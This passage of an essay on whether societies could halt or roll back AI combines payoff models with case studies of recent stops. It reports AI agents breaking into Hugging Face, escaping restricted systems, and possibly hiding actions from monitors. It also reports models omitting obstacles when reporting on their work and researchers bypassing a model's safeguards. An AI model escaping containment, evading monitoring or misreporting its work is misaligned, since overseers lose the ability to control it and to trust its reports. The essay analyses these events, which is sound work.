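An organisation that can afford a rollback may still lose business by carrying one out. If one bank takes its AI offline to correct it and people do the work more slowly, customers may move to banks that kept theirs running. The surviving banks would then be those whose directors had the power to shut their AI off but were too afraid of losing customers to use it.

A government can largely solve this problem within its own country with a rule that applies to every bank on the same day, but no government can impose such a rule on all countries. Futerman compares the international problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, though both would gain if they cooperated.

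An invented game illustrates this. Two blocs, A and B, each decide whether to halt the training of new AI systems. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both blocs prefer a joint halt, which gives each 3, to a race, which gives each 1. But if B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. Continuing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 1. This could happen even if both populations sincerely wanted a halt and both governments were trying to do what was best for their people.

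Now suppose the blocs agree to halt, and a bloc that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it loses 2 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, breaking the agreement is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. Keeping it is worth 3, so each bloc does better by keeping it when *p* is above 50%. Whether inspectors could catch violations that often depends on what they are looking for, since large data centres are much easier to find than secret research.

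Better inspections alone don't guarantee a halt, because two blocs that are already racing still have no reason to stop. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting, however good the inspectors are. The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what the blocs expect of each other. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will halt, then halting is worth 3*q* to A, while continuing is worth *q*(4 − 2*p*) + (1 − *q*). Halting is better when

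*p* × *q* > ½.

If inspectors catch three-quarters of violations, A needs to be more than 67% confident that B will halt. Even with perfect inspections, A needs to be more than 50% confident. A public announcement, or a halt that both sides begin on the same day, could help by raising that confidence, even if detection doesn't improve. A larger penalty would also help. If the penalty were 4 instead of 2, a joint halt would be stable as long as inspectors caught more than 25% of violations.

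The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 4 assigned to being the only bloc to build advanced AI. A government that thought the technology would probably kill everyone wouldn't value building it alone. If it valued building it alone at 2 instead of 4, it would halt whenever it expected the other bloc to halt, even without inspections.

The game also assumes that the blocs choose only once. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, thinks the people running the leading countries and AI companies would very likely face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each bloc can see what the other did in the last round, and halts until the other breaks the agreement and then continues in every later round. If each round has probability *d* of being followed by another, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while breaking it is worth 4 + *d*/(1 −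 *d*). Keeping it is better when *d* is above one third, even without a penalty for violations.

Futerman describes a one-shot game because a single violation might decide the outcome. One party could keep its AI running while everyone else stopped, outcompete them, and then stop too. If a few months of secret work gave one bloc a permanent lead, the threat that others would restart training the next year would not deter it. If the lead were small enough for the other bloc to close, Davidson's version would be more accurate. Which version fits better therefore depends mostly on how fast AI would improve during a violation.

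Both versions also assume the blocs gain equally from cooperating. But a halt might leave one ahead, and the other might demand chips or money in return for agreeing. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out in reply to Davidson that there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Two governments could therefore agree that a halt was better for both of them and still fail to agree on its terms.

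### Whether there is time to respond

Davidson is also more optimistic about dependence. Because gradual disempowerment would happen slowly, he expects people to understand it better as it happens and to respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with AI's help. In the extreme case, where everyone was losing power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to stop it. He concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

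That advice is risky for the benefits office. If the number of cases its staff can handle without AI falls by another 1,000 a day while everyone waits for clearer evidence, a sudden rollback takes 14 months instead of 12, and the backlog rises from 1.1 million to about 1.5 million. People may want a rollback more by then, but it will also cause them more disruption. Advance warning helps if the office uses the time to keep and train staff.

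Davidson's other main reply is that, without misaligned AI, leaders need not lose power along with everyone else, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he agrees that the public could lose its power to a small elite.

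Jan Kulveit replied that formal power may stop bringing real power. In the Middle Ages, the English king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say in how they are used. Similarly, a president could keep the legal authority to halt AI but be unable to use it because the government no longer worked the way it once did.

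Kulveit also thinks that people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems were aligned to the state as an institution, officials might just rubber-stamp the systems' decisions. If the systems were aligned to the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the rubber-stamping coming and change the systems' goals.

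Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. If presidents and chief executives lost power in the same way, they would probably notice and fight back. This history therefore only weakly supports the idea that leaders could lose the ability to halt AI without realising it, though it does show that leaders can keep their titles after losing the power that came with them.

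Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* questions whether society would become that dependent without resisting. He complains that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, as when job losses weaken workers politically and so lead to more job losses, but leave out feedback that counters it, such as workers organising against AI because it took their jobs. He also argues that people could react to what they expect AI to do before it happens. He calls a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI's development or use.

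Early opposition would help with the problem Collingridge identified, because people would demand control while it was still easy. In the benefits office, they would protest while staff could still decide 9,500 cases a day. But Jedlička doesn't claim they would win. He expects AI companies, their workers and other businesses that depend on AI to form a powerful bloc against them, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

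He also expects outcomes to differ between countries because their institutions differ. This makes a uniform slide into worldwide disempowerment less likely, but it could make a joint halt harder to arrange. If opponents of AI win in only one of the two blocs, the bloc where they win halts alone and gets the payoff of 0 in the game.

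## Learning from stops that have happened

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while its closest rival carried on, which made it a small-scale example of the bloc that halts alone. Its payoff was far above 0. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But the pause was far shorter than a halt that lasts for years, and OpenAI chose when it began and ended.

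The pause was a partial stop, meaning a real pause, ban, outage or withdrawal limited in scope, place or time. Partial stops are the only direct evidence of what happens when somebody tries to stop AI.

| Stop | Who wanted it, and who ordered it | What stopped | How long | What people used instead | Known cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | OpenAI | One kind of training on models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Existing products | Delays to research | Training resumed with more monitoring |
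| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | The same kind of training, and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Existing products | Not disclosed | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of one model | Permanent for that model | GPT-6 Astra | Nearly two months' delay | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Existing models | Not disclosed | Still under way in early December |
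| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government, which wanted to cut off foreign nationals | Everyone's access to two models | 19 days | Older Claude models | Lost access; a stricter filter afterwards | Access returned |
| Texas grid connections, 2026 | The governor | New data centres joining the grid | Until an energy audit ends | Existing data centres | Not known | The next governor wants a wider stop |
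| Local data centre votes, November 2026 | Local voters | Some new construction | From 180 days to 10 years, or with no end date | Sites elsewhere | Lost investment, including a $2 billion project | Most limits are new |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | Access from Italy | About four weeks | Other tools, or ways around the block | Brief disruption for some programmers | Access returned with new privacy controls |
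| England's exam algorithm, 2020 | Pupils and parents; the government gave way | Grades set by algorithm | Permanent | Teachers' grades | A jump in top grades | Exams returned later |

The table shows no case in which a public that wanted less AI got a halt in training. Most of the stops were short or narrow, and companies themselves chose all the stops that affected their training.

### Pauses the companies chose

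OpenAI's first pause came after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by each monitored workload.

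Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter that announced the pause, OpenAI also said it had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in southern Ohio, so it was preparing to do much more training even as it delayed some by a few weeks.

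The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

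OpenAI decided when it was safe to end the pause, even though it was losing time to it, and outsiders had only a limited part in checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

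OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done, as Bloomberg reported. But in October OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, which met the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

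The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, wasn't clearly safer than the models before it. In OpenAI's own tests, which thezvi reviews in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault was one of those that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The tests compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

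In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 30 November it had become more cautious. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next system by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors.

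Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. The same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote that developers needed shared safety standards so that the more careful ones would not fall behind. The next day, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a large Amazon model that anyone can download and modify.

Competition doesn't make every pause impossible, but these pauses were short. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about 4% in two weeks and about 65% in a year. A company that stops for two weeks therefore gives its rivals very little advantage, and its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

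The pauses are better evidence about how stopping works in practice. OpenAI stopped large parts of its training twice in three months and restarted it both times, which shows that a frontier developer can physically stop. At each company, a few executives could decide the matter among themselves. The public had no way to make them pause, or to make them stay paused once they had decided to resume.

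### An order from the government

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recent case of a government making a frontier developer withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release.

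Anthropic complied at once but disputed the reason. In its tests, several older and less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

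This was about as easy a test of a rollback as there could be. The model was three days old, so nobody had dismissed staff or redesigned a hospital around it, and customers could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before.

Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to the order, which was that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. If both statements are right, a US administration might already be able to stop new deployments by issuing a similar order each time a company released a model.

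That route has weaknesses. A court might object to a government using export controls this way, and the order stopped everyone's access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told companies to consider whether they need ways to identify foreign users. Once companies can do that, an identical order would leave Americans with access.

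The public had very little to do with the stop or its reversal. Officials acted on a technical report and reversed themselves 18 days later, before most voters could have formed an opinion. The case shows that officials have the means to impose a narrow stop, but not whether the public could get them to do so.

### Voters against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals differ slightly between trackers, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 out of 47.

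Spending doesn't seem to have helped the industry much. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was only 10 to 1, the companies spent far more and still lost by large margins. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that more than 78% of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, backed a limit on the size of new data centres that blocked a $2 billion Amazon project.

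This is strong evidence that local governments respond to residents, but many of the limits would do little to stop AI training. The most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts. A site of that size could run roughly 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden chips, they would need about 14 hours to complete a training run of the size the draft treaty would ban.

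Developers can also build elsewhere. The project that OpenAI joined in southern Ohio would have 320 times the capacity of a data centre at the 25-megawatt cap, even though Ohio had the most local measures of any state. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. According to the National Law Review, existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents after the vote because they will face less new competition.

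The voters also weren't necessarily thinking about AI. They worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and someone who opposes a data center nearby may be happy to use a chatbot. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article from an outlet that campaigns on the issue, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The total is well under 1% of the turnout in a normal midterm election.

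Texas could provide a larger test. Slade and colleagues report that its governor, Greg Abbott, paused new data centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). She takes office in January 2027. Texas has more than 400 data centres, which would presumably keep running if she imposed a moratorium.

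Slade and colleagues identify six newly elected governors who support moratoria, and say their victories threaten 41% of the American data centres awaiting construction. If all six followed through, developers would have less new computing power than they had planned. That would probably slow development, but companies could still use their existing data centres to train new models.

### Washington and Beijing

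In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Democrats won a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December and plans to revive the bill in the new Congress in January. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*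 reports.

By contrast, President Trump signed an accord in September with the heads of six technology companies that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and that Democrats who want binding rules will have difficulty passing them.

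If Trump vetoed a halt, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would still need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Passing the bill in the first place would also be hard, because opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters.

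A large majority of the public could therefore want a halt in 2027 and not get one. But AI did not create this obstacle, since the veto and the Senate's rules also apply to bills about farming and highways. The obstacle may also be temporary, because Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a public that still wanted a halt could by then have elected a president who agreed. A defeat in 2027 would be much stronger evidence that a halt takes a long time than that it is impossible.

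American and Chinese leaders have started talking about AI, but not about stopping it. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel to report serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

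Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a summit in Shenzhen during the same trip, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

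In the two-bloc game, talks like these might raise *q*, each side's confidence that the other would keep an agreement to halt. They don't yet raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat, because neither government has agreed to inspections.

### Italy's ban and the cancelled algorithms

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding privacy controls.

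The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians used tools for getting around online blocks more than before.

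The two economists later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 programmers and got a different result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to what losing AI would do to programmers in general. The quick recovery is also hard to interpret, because some people may have recovered by evading the ban. And ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had had time to forget how to work without it.

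*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Some officials concluded that their system didn't work well enough, and others faced lawsuits or public opposition. Many of these systems were much simpler than today's AI, but they did the kind of work that people would have to take back if governments rolled back AI.

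England's exam results in 2020 show how fast a government can drop an algorithm. The pandemic had prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so in August the exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets, and four days after the results came out, the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades.

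Ordinary people wanted a system withdrawn, and within a week it was. It helped that a substitute was already on file, since every teacher had submitted a grade for every pupil. The invented benefits office would have no such set of decisions to fall back on.

### Planes, reactors and ozone

Three stops outside AI were much larger. They differ from an AI halt or rollback in how many operators had to stop, what people could use instead, and what rivals stood to gain.

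| | US airspace, 2001 | Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1987 | A halt on AI training | An AI rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | Pilots of about 4,500 aircraft | Ten power companies | A few dozen producers, then their customers | A small number of developers in several countries | Most large organisations and many individuals |
| Substitutes | Cars, trains or staying put | Gas, coal, oil and saving electricity | Other chemicals and methods | Existing AI models | Trained staff, if enough remain |
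| What rivals could gain | Very little in two days | Cheaper energy than Japanese firms had | Little, because of limits on trade | Possibly a lasting lead | Lower costs |
| Duration | Two days for most airlines | Nearly two years with no reactor running | Permanent | Two weeks for the longest completed company pause in the first table | 19 days for Claude Fable 5 |

After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration told every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Ben Sliney, who gave the order, was on his first day as national operations manager. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission called the order unprecedented and found that about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. Airlines could fly again from 13 September.

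The FAA had never grounded all civilian flights before September 11, 2001, yet the order worked, which is encouraging for people who want a way to shut down AI. But the FAA's controllers could already talk to the pilots, who had strong reasons to obey. No authority has that kind of contact with everyone who runs an AI model. The planes also had somewhere to land. More than 200 flights diverted to Canada, where passengers were stranded but safe. A hospital that shuts down its AI in the middle of a working day can't put its patients' care on hold in the same way.

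Even this short stop was expensive. Within two weeks Congress had offered airlines $5 billion in direct aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Many Americans kept avoiding planes after the airspace reopened. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year because they drove instead. Fear of flying caused those deaths, not the closure itself, but anyone planning an AI rollback should still check whether the substitute is more dangerous than the AI.

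Japan's nuclear shutdown lasted much longer and has more in common with an AI rollback. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan had 54 reactors, which produced 25–30% of its electricity. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and stopped again in September 2013, leaving the country with no nuclear power until August 2015.

No one ordered the whole shutdown. Japanese law required each reactor to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, power companies by custom sought the consent of local leaders before restarting a reactor, and many leaders refused. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had no legal power to close the Hamaoka plant, so he asked its owner to close it, and the owner did. Japan's governors were in much the same position as the four humans on the invented council, who could stop AI only by refusing to renew its authority.

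Japan could manage without its reactors because its other power stations could burn more gas, oil and coal. Having these stations was like the benefits office keeping its trained caseworkers. In the summer of 2011 the government also ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15%. The government estimated that the extra fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year alone. Matthew Neidell and colleagues later found that higher electricity prices led people to use less heating and increased deaths in very cold weather.

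Support in Japan for stopping nuclear power didn't last. In 2023, an Asahi Shimbun poll found more support for restarting reactors than opposition for the first time since the Fukushima accident. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors were back in service, and in 2025 the government abandoned its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. A rollback of AI could be reversed too, particularly if people had to keep paying for it every month after the danger that prompted it seemed past.

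Japan also had little to fear from rivals who kept their reactors. Its manufacturers paid more for energy, but no other country could gain a permanent advantage in electricity during the shutdown. Governments worry that rivals could gain such an advantage in AI, so Japan's experience is more useful for judging whether AI deployment could be rolled back than whether one country could halt it alone.

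Competition between countries was a bigger obstacle to protecting the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges, spray cans and foam, were destroying the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. A country that stopped making them alone would have lost business to countries that didn't. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made staying out less attractive by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. In terms of the game, the treaty raised the penalty for continuing and shared out the gains from stopping.

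Governments phased out CFCs in steps. They first agreed to halve production by the end of the century, decided in 1990 to end it, and then brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had announced in 1988 that it would phase CFCs out, and it had substitutes to sell. A frontier AI company has no comparable product to replace more capable models, and shareholders who invested expecting growth would lose a lot in a permanent halt.

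The treaty mostly halted production and let existing use decline as equipment wore out. People could keep their old fridges until they broke, and some patients with asthma went on using CFC inhalers for years after ordinary production had ended in their countries. Governments could do something similar with AI by banning the training of new models and letting organisations replace existing systems as they went out of date. But software doesn't wear out, so someone can copy an old model onto new chips and run it indefinitely.

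The ban was also unusually easy to check, because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The scientists detected the violation from air samples, without entering any factories. Scientists abroad couldn't detect a small, secret AI training run this way, because it leaves nothing in the air for them to measure.

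### The attempts that left no trace

These cases are easy to find because the attempts succeeded. A list of them leaves out failed attempts, such as the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The institute asked every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

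Suppose people launch 100 campaigns against technologies and 10 succeed, and historians write about 9 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures. Anyone who reads all the histories would think that half of such campaigns succeed, when only 10% do. Redden and colleagues' list of 61 cancelled algorithms has the same limitation, because it doesn't include systems that governments kept despite opposition.

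Some successes are easy to overlook too. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Few people think of this as a technology that society stopped, because it never had an industry or customers.

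## Judging how far the evidence reaches

Even a complete list of past attempts, including every failure, would leave out the cases people argue about most. No country has gone a year without AI after coming to depend on it, and the leading developers have never all stopped training together. What would happen in either case is a far counterfactual, a "what if" whose conditions lie well outside anything yet observed. People can still reason about such cases, but some methods deserve much more trust than others.

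### Inside and outside the data

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they apply a formula beyond the data behind it. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, imagine a formula that adds $1,000 to a person's annual income for each extra year of education. It may be accurate for one more year, but for 50 more years it predicts an extra $50,000, which is silly even though the calculation is the same. The usual margin of error gives little warning, because statisticians calculate it on the assumption that the formula is right.

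King and Zeng's test checks whether a case lies within the range of the data. If each observed case is a point on a chart, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Estimating a case inside the hull is interpolation, and estimating one outside it is extrapolation. Extrapolation usually depends more on the model, so researchers can get very different answers from formulas that fit the data equally well.

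They applied the test to data on the world's countries. A hypothetical change to autocracy in Poland in 1990 fell inside the hull, because there had already been autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects. The same change in Canada in 1996 fell outside it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has stopped some or all of its AI use three times: 5% of use for 30 days, 20% for 14 days, and all of it for 0.2 days (about five hours). On a chart of share against days, these stops form a triangle with corners at (0.05, 30), (0.2, 14) and (1.0, 0.2). At a share of 20%, the triangle covers stops of 14 to about 25 days, so a 20-day stop, (0.2, 20), lies inside it. A year without any AI, (1.0, 365), lies far outside, because the society's only complete stop ended the same day.

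King and Zeng measure how far a case lies outside the hull by taking the difference between two cases on each axis, dividing it by the range of the data on that axis, and averaging the results. A case more than 1 away from any data point must be outside the hull. The 20-day stop is 0.1 from its nearest data point, while the year without AI is about 6.1 from its nearest.

Three invented formulas show why this matters. Let *s* be the share of AI use that stops and *d* the number of days. The cost is in days of the society's whole AI-supported output:

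- Losses level off as people find other ways to work: 100*s*(1 − e^(−*d*/100)).
- Losses stay constant from day to day: *sd*.
- Losses compound as one failure causes others: *sd*(1 + *sd*/100).

| Stop | Level off | Constant | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 30 days (observed) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% for 14 days (observed) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| All for 0.2 days (observed) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
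| 20% for 20 days | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| All for 365 days | 97 | 365 | 1,697 |

Someone planning the 20-day stop could use any of the three formulas, but for the year without AI, the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest. We can't tell from the three past stops which formula is right unless someone measured their costs accurately enough to distinguish 1.3 from 1.5.

King and Zeng also prove that the room for disagreement grows with distance. If two formulas give about the same answer at the centre of the data, then roughly

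|*g*₁(*x*) − *g*₂(*x*)| ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × (distance from *x* to the centre),

where *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are their predictions for case *x*, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are limits on how steeply each can rise or fall. This is a ceiling, so the formulas may still agree a long way out. The proof also assumes that neither formula makes a sudden jump. That assumption could fail for AI. MIT's account of a model of AI and shared knowledge, for example, includes a critical threshold for the amount a community knows. If a real society had such a threshold, a stop only slightly larger than any before it might turn out very differently.

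The result of the test depends on which facts the chart includes. If all three stops happened while experienced staff were still employed, a stop of 20% for 20 days after those staff had left would be a new kind of case, and adding a third axis for trained staff would put it outside the hull. Even a case inside the hull may be far from any real example, particularly when there are only three.

A chart for a halt would instead show what share of frontier training stopped and for how long. The longest completed company pause in the record above lasted two weeks and covered only some of one developer's training. A two-year halt by every leading developer would be far outside the data in both share and length.

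*Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics of the test, argues for checking against data when researchers aren't certain which formula is right. When they have good reason to trust a theory, they can draw conclusions beyond the data. For example, we know without observing a year-long halt that a chip without electricity will do no computing, but we have no comparable knowledge of how voters would feel in the eleventh month.

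### Asking a fair "what if"

Historians can't rerun the past, so they have had to work out what makes one "what if" better than another. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria in 1996, and *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each of them. One "what if" about AI is the claim that if 80% of American voters firmly wanted a halt to frontier training from 2027, they would have one by 2032.

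| Criterion | What it requires of this claim |
|---|---|
| Clarity | State the wish and the halt exactly, and change one cause at a time |
| Logical consistency | Don't explain the halt with principles that contradict one another |
| Historical consistency | Change as few known facts about the United States as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Fit well-established theories of how legislatures and companies behave |
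| Statistical consistency | Fit what is known about how often such majorities get their way |
| Projectability | Derive predictions from the same principles and check them elsewhere |

It is hard to change only one cause in a hypothetical, because the outcome can depend on how that change came about. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread, but if he hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. A wish for a halt could likewise come from a sudden disaster, which might bring emergency powers within days, or from ten years of campaigning, which would give companies time to organise against it. Anyone making the claim about 2032 needs to specify which of these they mean.

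Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, doubts that anyone can change one thing and keep the rest of history the same. If Richard Nixon had won the presidency in 1960, it seems reasonable to think he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had toppled Castro, there would have been no missiles in Cuba to bomb.

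If 80% of voters firmly wanted a halt for five years, they would presumably choose different candidates, and ambitious politicians would respond. An analyst who assumes that shift in opinion but keeps the 2026 Congress will underestimate what voters could get. Companies would react too, perhaps by moving abroad before the law passed, and ignoring that would lead the analyst to overestimate what voters could get.

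Later events can also undo an outcome. Lebow cites two historians who think that if the Spanish Armada had conquered England in 1588, the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. A halt to AI deployment that began in 2032 might be over by 2034, so anyone who claims that voters could get one should say how long it would last.

Lebow's strongest complaint is about the criteria that require established theories and statistics. Political scientists have few of either, so applying those criteria strictly would rule out most interesting questions. Virmajoki would keep several rival theories and map the possible histories that each allows, which is a sensible approach here. Krueger expects people's leverage to shrink gradually and Duvenaud expects it to drop once they become redundant, but on both views the public keeps some leverage while the economy still needs workers. That shared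 conclusion is safer than one that depends on either view being right.

### Wishes that people hide

Any hypothetical about public wishes has to start from what people want now, which may differ from what they say they want. Kuran (1989) uses this gap in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike a government often hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out alone is dangerous. Kuran calls this preference falsification. As more people speak out, it becomes safer for others to join them.

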